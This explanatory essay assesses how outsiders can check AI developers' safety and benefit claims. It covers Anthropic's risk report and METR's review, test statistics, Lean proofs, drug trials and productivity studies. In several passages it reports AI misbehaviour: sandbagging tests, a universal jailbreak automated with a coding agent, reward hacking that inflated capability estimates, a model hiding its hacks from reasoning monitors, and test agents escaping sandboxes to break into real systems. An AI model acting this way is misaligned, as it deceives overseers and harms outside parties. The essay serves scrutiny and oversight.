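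2. Find the threshold, and check whether the developer fixed it before the test. A developer that sets a threshold afterwards can put it just above whatever the model scored. Earlier versions of a safety framework or system card often settle this. Check also what the developer must do when a model crosses the threshold.

3. Check which version of the model the developer tested, with what tools and how much elicitation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest budget. A low score on a small budget shows the least a model can do, not the most.

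4. Check the sample and the comparison group. Look for the number of trials or people and how the testers chose them. If novices using a model write a good laboratory plan, that says little about the model until similar novices have tried with only a search engine.

5. Ask what result would have counted against the claim. OpenAI describes a test of whether its model GPT-5.5 would do badly on purpose, in which the outside evaluator Apollo led the model to understand that high scores might block its release. Wrong answers would have been a warning sign, but the model answered correctly. By contrast, if a developer would treat a low score on a test of a dangerous ability as reassuring and a high score as inconclusive, the test can only produce good news.

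6. Look for outside replication. The best kind is a separate group running its own tests. A review of the developer's results is weaker but still useful. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz notes in a commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, that it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

7. Note what the developer redacted, why, and who saw the full text. At the top of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents inside four developers, METR tells readers that the companies redacted nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. Without a statement like that, readers can't tell whether a missing paragraph contained a trade secret or the main objection.

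Samadi turns similar questions into a score out of 100, based on ratings from 0 to 4 in eight weighted categories. Safeguards and remaining risk carry the most weight, because "many public safety claims collapse at that point". Developers get little or no credit for work they don't report, and partial credit for redactions they explain. Samadi tried the method on OpenAI's promise to publish test results for major deployments, and gave it 3 rather than 4 for scope because OpenAI partly decides in private what counts as "major".

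Samadi admits that the weights are only approximate. The framework's separate label for confidence in the evidence is more useful, because a developer can explain every step clearly without releasing any of the data. Even a claim that passes all seven steps could be wrong, since a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### What a test with no failures can establish

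Suppose a developer runs 300 trials of a safeguard and it never fails. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because 300 trials might simply have missed the failures. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a developer reports no failures in 300 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or about 1%. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. If the failure rate were any higher, the developer would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. So a product that handles a million requests a day could still fail up to 10,000 times a day.

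| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures in a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | About 0.0001% | 1 |

The real rate may be far below the bound, but the test can't show that. So when a developer reports a zero, the first thing to look for is the number of trials. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems in tests where its predecessor did so 56% of the time. A few dozen tests would be enough to show a real improvement, but not that Astra's rate is below 1%.

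The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real use. If the 300 trials are really 30 scenarios, each reworded ten times, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, in which case the bound goes back up to about 10%.

Neither assumption holds for misuse. Attackers look for a request that works, then repeat it and share it, so their requests aren't a random sample. OpenAI reports that the UK institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got past the safeguards across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. The testers then used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build software that applied the pattern automatically. The average failure rate across ordinary requests doesn't show how often an attacker with such a tool would succeed.

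Tests can also miss rare failures. Suppose a model always does something harmful in one unusual situation, which comes up in one of every 10,000 requests. A representative set of 300 trials would miss it 97% of the time, yet it would happen about 100 times a day in a product with a million daily requests. Running more trials wouldn't help if the testers left that situation out because they never thought of it. For a catastrophe, even one failure in a million requests may be far too many, so a developer also needs an argument about why the model couldn't do the harm or what would stop it.

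### Anthropic's February 2026 claim about automated research

In a short section of its February risk report, Anthropic concludes that the risk of a catastrophe from AI models automating research and making technology advance too fast to control is "very low". The claim covers Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and its weaker models. It covers both the risk that Anthropic's models add to the risk from everyone else and the risk if all developers had similar models and practices. METR points out that the claim does not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

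The wording of Anthropic's conclusion varies, which makes the rating harder to follow over time. Anthropic first writes that the model's limits are sufficient to consider the risk "low for the time being", and two pages later that the risk is "very low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the August rating as staying at "low", but "low" is higher than the rating in the February report's summary table.

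The argument, with its unstated step filled in, is:

1. Opus 4.6 can't fully automate AI research and isn't very close to doing so.
2. AI research is a good early indicator of what models can do in other important fields.
3. A model that can't fully automate research can't speed it up enough to cause a catastrophe.
4. Therefore the risk is very low.

Anthropic gave five pieces of evidence for the first premise.

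| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average |
| Internal tests of improving machine-learning code and training small models | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Internal tests based on scaled-down research projects | Scored 0.613, above the "rule-out" threshold of 0.6 |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | "None" thought it met the threshold |
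| Tracking how fast successive models improve | Fairly steady progress, with low confidence |

The third result, Opus 4.6's score of 0.613, deserves the most attention. Anthropic would have concluded from a score below 0.6, a threshold the test designer chose by judgment, that the model was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Because the model scored higher, the test could no longer support that conclusion. The score doesn't prove that the model could do a researcher's job, since small, well-defined tasks leave out much of the work. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the score, but it didn't count the result against its conclusion, even though it would have counted a score below 0.6 in favour.

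Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months if people improved its tools and scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work). Staff said the model couldn't manage week-long, ambiguous tasks by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

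### What METR found wrong with it

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, an internal review of the report and other unpublished material. METR published its review in May 2026 and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

The main problem with the survey was its answer options. The lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". People who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as people who thought it was 45%, so even if all 16 had chosen it, their answers wouldn't have justified the words "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage.

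METR treated the small sample as a minor issue. If the 16 were a random sample of staff with independent opinions, a unanimous "no" would still be compatible with about 17% of all staff thinking "yes". They were actually colleagues who could influence each other. But asking more people wouldn't help much if none of them could judge the question well. METR has run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and it doubts that people estimate such effects well. It was especially sceptical that they could guess how much more a model could do with better tools when they had only used it briefly.

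The survey's framing may also have pushed answers downward. Anthropic called it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff it was a main input in deciding whether ASL-4, a stricter safety level, applied. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could anchor people to the answer that the model wasn't ready.

Five of the 16 did not initially choose the lowest option. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify their answers and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Following up only with people who gave worrying answers biases the result, because people who underestimated the model are not asked to reconsider. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, but had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. One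 of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.

METR also rejected the third premise, and better survey questions wouldn't have fixed its flaw. AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. If that choice had previously taken a tenth of the total time and AI did the rest almost instantly, research could go up to ten times faster without full automation, provided computing power didn't run short.

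Anthropic's threshold, which it quotes in the same section, includes models that "otherwise dramatically accelerate" research. Anthropic addresses only full automation in its argument, but concludes that the models don't meet the threshold at all. Its survey provided some evidence of acceleration, as staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. People's estimates of their own productivity are unreliable, and doubling productivity might not double the speed of research. But Anthropic should have discussed the median estimate before ruling out a dramatic acceleration.

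METR thought the second premise was probably true but wanted Anthropic to argue for it. Progress in automating AI research might not give early warning about biology, for example.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the original report. During the review, Anthropic supplied more evidence, including an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes. This meaningfully lowered METR's estimate of the risk, but not enough for METR to call it very low. METR ultimately agreed with the conclusion because of its own evaluations and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. That public use is good evidence, but Anthropic couldn't have had it when it decided to release the model.

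METR reviewed the report as it received it, then wrote an updated version of the review that assumes two corrections it expected from Anthropic. Anthropic would acknowledge the missing answer and describe the improvements to scaffolding as "modest", as the survey question had. According to Samadi, Anthropic updated the report on May 26. The corrections make the description of the survey more accurate but don't make the survey more informative, and METR's verdict is the same in both versions. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, but didn't use it or redact anything.

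A careful outsider could have made most of the important criticisms without METR's access. The sample size, the 50% cut-off, the score of 0.613 and the gap between automation and acceleration were in the public report, and the five initial answers were in the Opus 4.6 system card. Only someone with inside access could have found the missing answer or the leading title.

### Reporting standards that help readers

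Some of this checking would be easier if developers described their tests in a standard way. STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a 2025 proposal for such a standard, starting with tests of chemical and biological abilities. Developers following it would explain which threat a test relates to, what the questions are like, how the testers elicited the model's abilities and graded its answers, how people performed on the same test, and how the developer drew its conclusion from the scores.

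OpenAI published its playbook in May 2026, mainly for outside evaluators testing models that act as agents. It wants each report to include:

- the claim that the test should support, and enough about the tasks to see what they measure
- the exact system, including its tools, scaffolding, reasoning setting and safeguards
- the budget, such as the number of attempts, time and cost
- the elicitation methods
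- the checks for anything that could have distorted the result

OpenAI distinguishes claims about what a model can do, how well safeguards hold, and how models compare, because each needs a different test setup. Testers measuring what a model can do should give it the best tools and scaffolding that a capable user would have. For a fair comparison, they should usually give both models the same tools and scaffolding, even if one could do better with different ones. A test of safeguards should use the strongest attack that a realistic opponent could carry out.

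The budget matters because a low success rate can still be dangerous. If an attack works once in 50 attempts and each attempt costs $50, a success costs $2,500 on average, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI therefore recommends reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

Checking for distortion can greatly change a test result. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the model at first seemed able to complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, or getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Other faults, such as refusals or tasks with missing files, make a model look less capable than it is.

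OpenAI has a stake in how others test its models. In its playbook, it asks evaluators to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own product, though it reasonably argues that tests should include the tools people use. The playbook also allows omissions for security or confidentiality, and leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment. It is therefore more useful for checking a claim that a model is unable to hack a network than a claim that the model wouldn't try.

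### Why damaging admissions deserve more weight

A developer has a reason to publish good news about its safety even when the evidence is poor, but much less reason to publish bad news unless it is true. Suppose a company would announce a favourable finding 90% of the time if it were true and, because of wishful analysis, 45% of the time if it were false. The announcement then only doubles the odds that the finding is true. If the company would announce a damaging finding 30% of the time if it were true and 1% of the time if it were false, that announcement multiplies the odds by 30. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever an admission would hurt the developer.

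Google made an admission of this kind in October 2026, when *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

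Anyone monitoring only the written reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If the signs of hacking rose in proportion to the actual number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were later about 126, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. For comparison, Google did a similar run in which the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning. The model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

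Google had little reason to invent a mistake in its own training, so the account is probably true. But the admission did Google little harm, because the run was small and not part of any production model, and the result supports Google's policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning. The account is good evidence that such penalties can teach a model to hide its shortcuts, but readers can infer little from it about how often Google makes this kind of mistake.

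A company can also admit one problem and keep quiet about another. Less than a month earlier, Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test. Until then, Google had been one of the few AI labs that hadn't disclosed a security lapse, and readers could have taken its silence to mean that it hadn't had one.

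Even experts can mistake a developer's silence about a problem for evidence that it avoided the problem. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for mistakes similar to Google's and applauds OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in avoiding them. OpenAI later disclosed that in some of its training, the AI graders that help determine a model's rewards had seen the model's chain of thought. It also argued that this hadn't made its models harder to monitor. The admission deserves extra weight, but the claim that the mistake did no harm favours OpenAI and needs the usual checks. An outside review of that claim, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

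## What evidence supports the promised benefits?

Benefit claims are often easier to check than safety claims, because a benefit usually produces something outsiders can examine. Anyone can download a published proof, a laboratory can test a protein, and a researcher can time programmers at work. These checks vary a lot in what an outsider needs and how long they take.

| Claim | What an outsider needs to check it | How long it takes |
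|---|---|---|
| AI proved a theorem | A computer-readable proof and a powerful computer | Hours or days |
| AI designed a protein that works | The design and a laboratory | Weeks or months |
| A drug designed with AI helps patients | A clinical trial with a control group | Years |
| AI makes workers or students better off | A comparison with similar people who don't use it | Months or years |
| AI will cure most major diseases | Nothing would be enough yet | 5 to 10 years, if Amodei is right |

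### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function whose zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that it was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean rather than as a conventional paper. Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical arguments precisely enough for a computer to check.

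*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that someone, in practice a computer, has checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, and one bad step makes the proof fail on everyone's computer. People can therefore check the proof from its files alone, without knowing how Anthropic trained Claude or trusting what the company says about it.

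The computer can easily check the wrong theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. If someone forgets to exclude zero, the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, but a different mistake might produce a true statement that is much easier to prove than the real theorem.

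Lean code released with a paper doesn't always cover the paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, and about 45% of them came with some Lean code. Xena found around 38 cases in which the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but people who read in a company announcement that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

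The Riemann proof doesn't have this problem, because experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib, and dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same result.

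The checking programs can also have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a spike in bug discoveries that year, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof its users wanted, though Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this without being asked. The usual defence is to run several checkers by different programmers, since they probably won't all have the same bug. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. It accepted the Riemann proof, as did the other checkers the community used.

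*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo and links to the scripts so that anyone can repeat it. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no other unproved assumptions.

Anyone who wants to check the proofs does need a big computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent one with 96 processor cores. But on November 25, a group at Anthropic posted a version of the Riemann proof with only about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein has checked that one too.

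These checks establish that the hypothesis is true. They don't establish how much of the work Claude did, for which readers have Alpöge's account that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". They don't explain the proof either. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who calls the computer "way pickier than I am" but doesn't yet understand the proof. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is already 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove.

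How much good the proof does is a separate matter. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, and the consequences worked out in hundreds of papers and books are now theorems. They also hope the proof contains new ideas they can use elsewhere, but Williams thinks it is too long and rough for anyone to know yet.

It is also hard to say how much sooner the result came because of AI. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. But Alessandro Maria Masullo had already shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, which mathematicians are still working through. If that proof is correct, AI may have brought the result forward by only a few months.

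Very few other claims about AI can be settled with a proof. The Riemann hypothesis is a fixed statement, and any proof of it would be finite. But whether a drug is safe depends on how a wide range of people react to it, and whether a model will resist misuse depends on requests nobody has thought of yet.

### Proteins and a drug for lung scarring

Four days after the Riemann proof, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins based on the models' designs had bound to five targets. Designing such proteins is useful because many drugs work by binding to a particular protein in the body.

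凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that GPT-6.2 was given the three-dimensional structures of five targets and designed small proteins to fit them. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which candidates to test. OpenAI worked with the protein company Onava on the experiments. Of the 322 designs they tested, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for every target.

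The 10.9% rate has a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, so the underlying rate is probably between 7% and 14%. RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, achieved 19% in its original paper. The two rates come from separate experiments, so they don't show which model is better, but they give a laboratory no reason to switch to GPT-6 for this task. Specialised models also did part of the work, so the 10.9% doesn't measure GPT-6 alone.

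Success rates were much higher in a second round, which redesigned parts of existing antibodies, an easier task than inventing a new molecule. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), 70% bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of antibodies used as medicines, 66% could still bind.

On MotifBench, a computer-based test of protein design, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised model. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The internal model's result is OpenAI's best evidence that a general model can overtake a specialised one in biology, but nobody has yet confirmed the result in a laboratory, and outsiders can't use the model.

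Binding is also only an early step toward a medicine, which has to reach the right tissue, avoid harming the patient and treat the disease. Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is much further along. The disease scars the lungs and often kills. The 2024 paper *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how researchers used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to generate a molecule that blocks it. They went from the target to a candidate ready for preclinical development in about 18 months, and then tested its safety in 78 healthy people.

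The next trial, in China, gave 71 patients one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for up to 12 weeks. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* says the trial was meant to test safety and tolerability. Patients generally tolerated the drug, with rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air at the end of the trial than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less.

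This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people. With so few, a single patient who improved by 900 millilitres for unrelated reasons would raise the group's average by 50 millilitres. Twelve weeks is also a short time in a disease that gets worse over years.

The Phase 3 trial should give a much better answer. Insilico Medicine (2026), the company developing the drug, announced the first patient's dose on September 9. 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026) reports that the trial is designed to recruit 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and follow them for 52 weeks. Patients are randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors know which. The main measure is how fast lung capacity declines in a year. Readers won't need to trust Insilico's AI to interpret the result, because the fairness of the comparison doesn't depend on how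 the molecule was discovered.

Rentosertib also gives some idea of how long medical progress takes even with AI. If things go well, the trial's lead investigator expects approval in three to four years, in 2029 or 2030. In the month the trial started, Amodei wrote that AI could cure "most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", or between 2031 and 2036. So one of the most advanced AI-designed drugs, already in human trials by 2024, might reach patients only a year or two before that period begins. It would treat a single disease, and even if the trial succeeds, the drug might only slow that disease.

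Amodei doesn't define "cure", "most" or "major" in that sentence, and "could" makes the forecast hard to disprove. One lung drug and 35 proteins don't refute it either, because he expects future AI to be far more capable. They are good evidence that AI can help with early drug discovery, but very little evidence about the rest of the promise.

### What studies of work have found

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) tests models on tasks that professionals in 44 occupations created from their own work. Experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional a little under half the time. OpenAI had little reason to inflate a competitor's score. OpenAI also estimated that models did the tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts, but this left out the time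 people would spend supervising the model and correcting its output.

The Anthropic Economic Index, which began in 2025, sorts anonymised conversations with Claude by the kind of work involved. It is good evidence of what people try to do with Claude, but not of whether they succeed. *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI. The average estimated time saving was about 80%. However, these estimates of Claude's usefulness came from Claude itself, and they couldn't account for the time people spent checking its answers after the conversation ended.

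METR's 2025 trial directly measured how long 16 experienced programmers took to complete 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers took about 20% longer when they could use it, though they had expected it to make them 24% faster and still believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

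METR collected that data between February and June 2025, so the slowdown may be weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. The programmers' mistake about their own speed remains more relevant, because companies still rely on people's impressions of how much AI helps them, as Anthropic did in the staff survey for its February risk report.

METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and more programmers, but concluded that the data were unreliable. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reprints its explanation. Many more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who volunteered. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how much time they spent on any one task.

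Refusals like these probably make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves a quarter of the total. But if the programmer withholds the five tasks that AI speeds up, to avoid having to do them without it, the researchers will measure no saving. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, and this kind of trial will get harder to run.

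Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded in 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November 2026.

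How much money that saves a client depends on the cost of finding out which results are good. Suppose the AI succeeds with probability p, and that running it and checking its work costs a fraction k of the professional's price. If the work isn't good enough, the client throws it away and pays the professional in full. The average cost, as a fraction of the professional's price, is then

k + (1 − p).

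Using the AI saves money only if p is greater than k. If k is 10%, a client would have paid 7.5% more on average by trying the 2025 agent first, but would pay about 31% less with Fable 5.2. If checking is so hard that k is 50%, even Fable 5.2 isn't worth trying. This calculation also assumes that clients can recognise bad work, but some hire a professional because they can't.

The research group Epoch AI reported less flattering results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models were as good as a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, even though the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

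Epoch also found that the models tended to stick with their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own work to better work by people. The last finding is a reason to doubt any study in which a model judges its own usefulness. Epoch tested only its own kind of work, which is unusually open-ended because researchers often have to decide what is worth finding out. Its results therefore don't contradict the Remote Labor Index, which covers freelance projects that come with a client's brief.

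### Does AI help students learn?

Hardly any of the research on AI in education can show whether AI improves learning. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, of which only 52, or about 3%, could test cause and effect. In those studies, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither kind of use helped consistently.

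Most of the other papers can't separate the effect of AI from differences between students who use it and those who don't. Keen students, who would have done well anyway, may try new tools first. Or struggling students may turn to AI because they are behind. A simple comparison of grades would make AI look helpful in the first case and harmful in the second.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2024) shows that AI's effect on learning depends on how students use it. In an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints designed by teachers improved even more in practice, and did about as well on the exam as students who had never had AI. A developer who measured only practice scores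 could have reported that both versions were successful.

### From what AI can do to what people gain

The chatbot in Turkey was good at mathematics, which was part of the problem. A capable system benefits people only if it provides something they lacked and they use it in a way that helps them. Williams suggests that AI models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, because skill in abstract fields may not carry over to ordinary life. In their announcements, developers usually report what a model can do, because that is quick to measure, and leave readers to assume the benefit.

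Averages can also hide large differences between workers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 14% more problems per hour on average, but novices and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced and skilled hardly improved. The study is some of the best evidence that AI helps people at work. But experienced agents might reasonably feel worse off if their skills are now less scarce, and a rise in output doesn't determine whether the workers or the company get the extra money.

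Even a clear benefit from today's AI doesn't show that anyone needs to build AGI. Insilico's drug and RFdiffusion's 19% result both came from AI designed for drug discovery, the kind of specialised system that Suleyman prefers. The Riemann proof is better evidence for general systems, because Claude is a general-purpose model, but it didn't require a smarter model than the one Anthropic already had. To justify the next system, a developer needs evidence that it could probably do something valuable that existing systems can't.

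Developers reply that the largest gains are still to come. Amodei expects cures, much faster economic growth and a world of abundance. The modest gains so far are not a good reason to dismiss this, because AI's abilities have been growing faster than even careful forecasters expect. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by the end of 2026. Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index was more than 16 times the best agent's score a year earlier.

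But fast progress on tests is mainly evidence of capability. Outsiders can check the promise of cures long before 2036 by looking at clinical trials. If rentosertib's three to four years from the start of Phase 3 to approval is typical, a cure approved in 2031 has to start Phase 3 by about 2028. Companies list such trials in public registries before they know the results. If AI is going to cure most major diseases on Amodei's schedule, the registries should soon list many more trials like Insilico's, for many more diseases and with more ambitious aims than slowing a decline.

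## What stops outsiders from checking for themselves?

Anyone can look up a drug trial in a public registry, but AI safety tests have no equivalent. An outsider who wants to check a developer's safety claim needs access to the right model, permission to publish, money for the test, and a model that stays the same long enough for someone else to repeat the work. Developers control most of these, partly for good reasons.

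### What queries, weights and records can reveal

Most outside testers have only black-box access, meaning they can send a model requests and read its replies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares this with two fuller kinds of access. White-box access lets an evaluator examine and modify the model's inner workings, including its weights. Outside-the-box access covers records of how the developer trained, tested and deployed the model.

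| What the evaluator has | What the evaluator can do | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Run tests and try jailbreaks | How the model responds to inputs nobody tried, and whether a refusal came from the model or a separate filter |
| Weights | Calculate stronger attacks, study the model's internal activity, retrain it to look for hidden abilities | What the training data contained and why the developer made its choices |
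| Training and testing records | Trace faults to the data, spot shortcuts in the developer's work, check unpublished results | How the model behaves in situations the developer never tested |

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to please users with different politics. If the evaluator can only query the model, they can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal, ask the same questions and compare the answers. Even if the answers match on a thousand questions, they could differ on the next. With access to the weights, the evaluator can also check whether the model's internal activity differs between the two users. Finding no difference there would be stronger evidence that the model treats them alike, although the search might have missed one.

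Retraining a model can expose abilities that safety training hid but did not remove. Researchers have undone most of the safeguards in some language models by training them on a small number of harmful examples. Training records can reveal problems that neither method would find easily. For example, researchers who examined widely used public datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Outsiders cannot examine a closed laboratory's training data in this way.

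*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results come from the actual system and reflect how it would behave in practice. Querying a model is enough to check a claim that it can draft a tax return, but provides much weaker support for a claim that it can't help anyone build a weapon.

Ordinary subscribers don't even get good black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a released product's safeguards can hide the model's full ability, and that usage limits may prevent testers from running enough trials. Invited evaluators get more access, but often only briefly. For example, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

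### Why developers limit access

Developers worry about leaks. An evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token may be able to work out details of its architecture, and one who studies its safety classifiers may learn how to defeat them. An evaluator who works for several companies could also carry know-how between them. But employees carry know-how too. Casper and colleagues note that developers regularly try to hire each other's researchers, and think auditors under similar legal and physical controls need not be a greater risk than staff. The risk of leaks therefore justifies careful control of access, but it is a poor reason to limit every evaluator to queries.

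A newer worry is that the tests themselves are dangerous. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents in which outside testers had deliberately lowered its models' safeguards. The UK institute had given AI agents internet access to find hacking tools, and some went beyond the simulated network they were meant to attack. Two of the 19 events it identified involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which in one case used an access token that another company's agent had left exposed. At Irregular, a security company, a configuration mistake connected a test to the internet, and the model broke into a real website that happened to have the same name as the fictional target.

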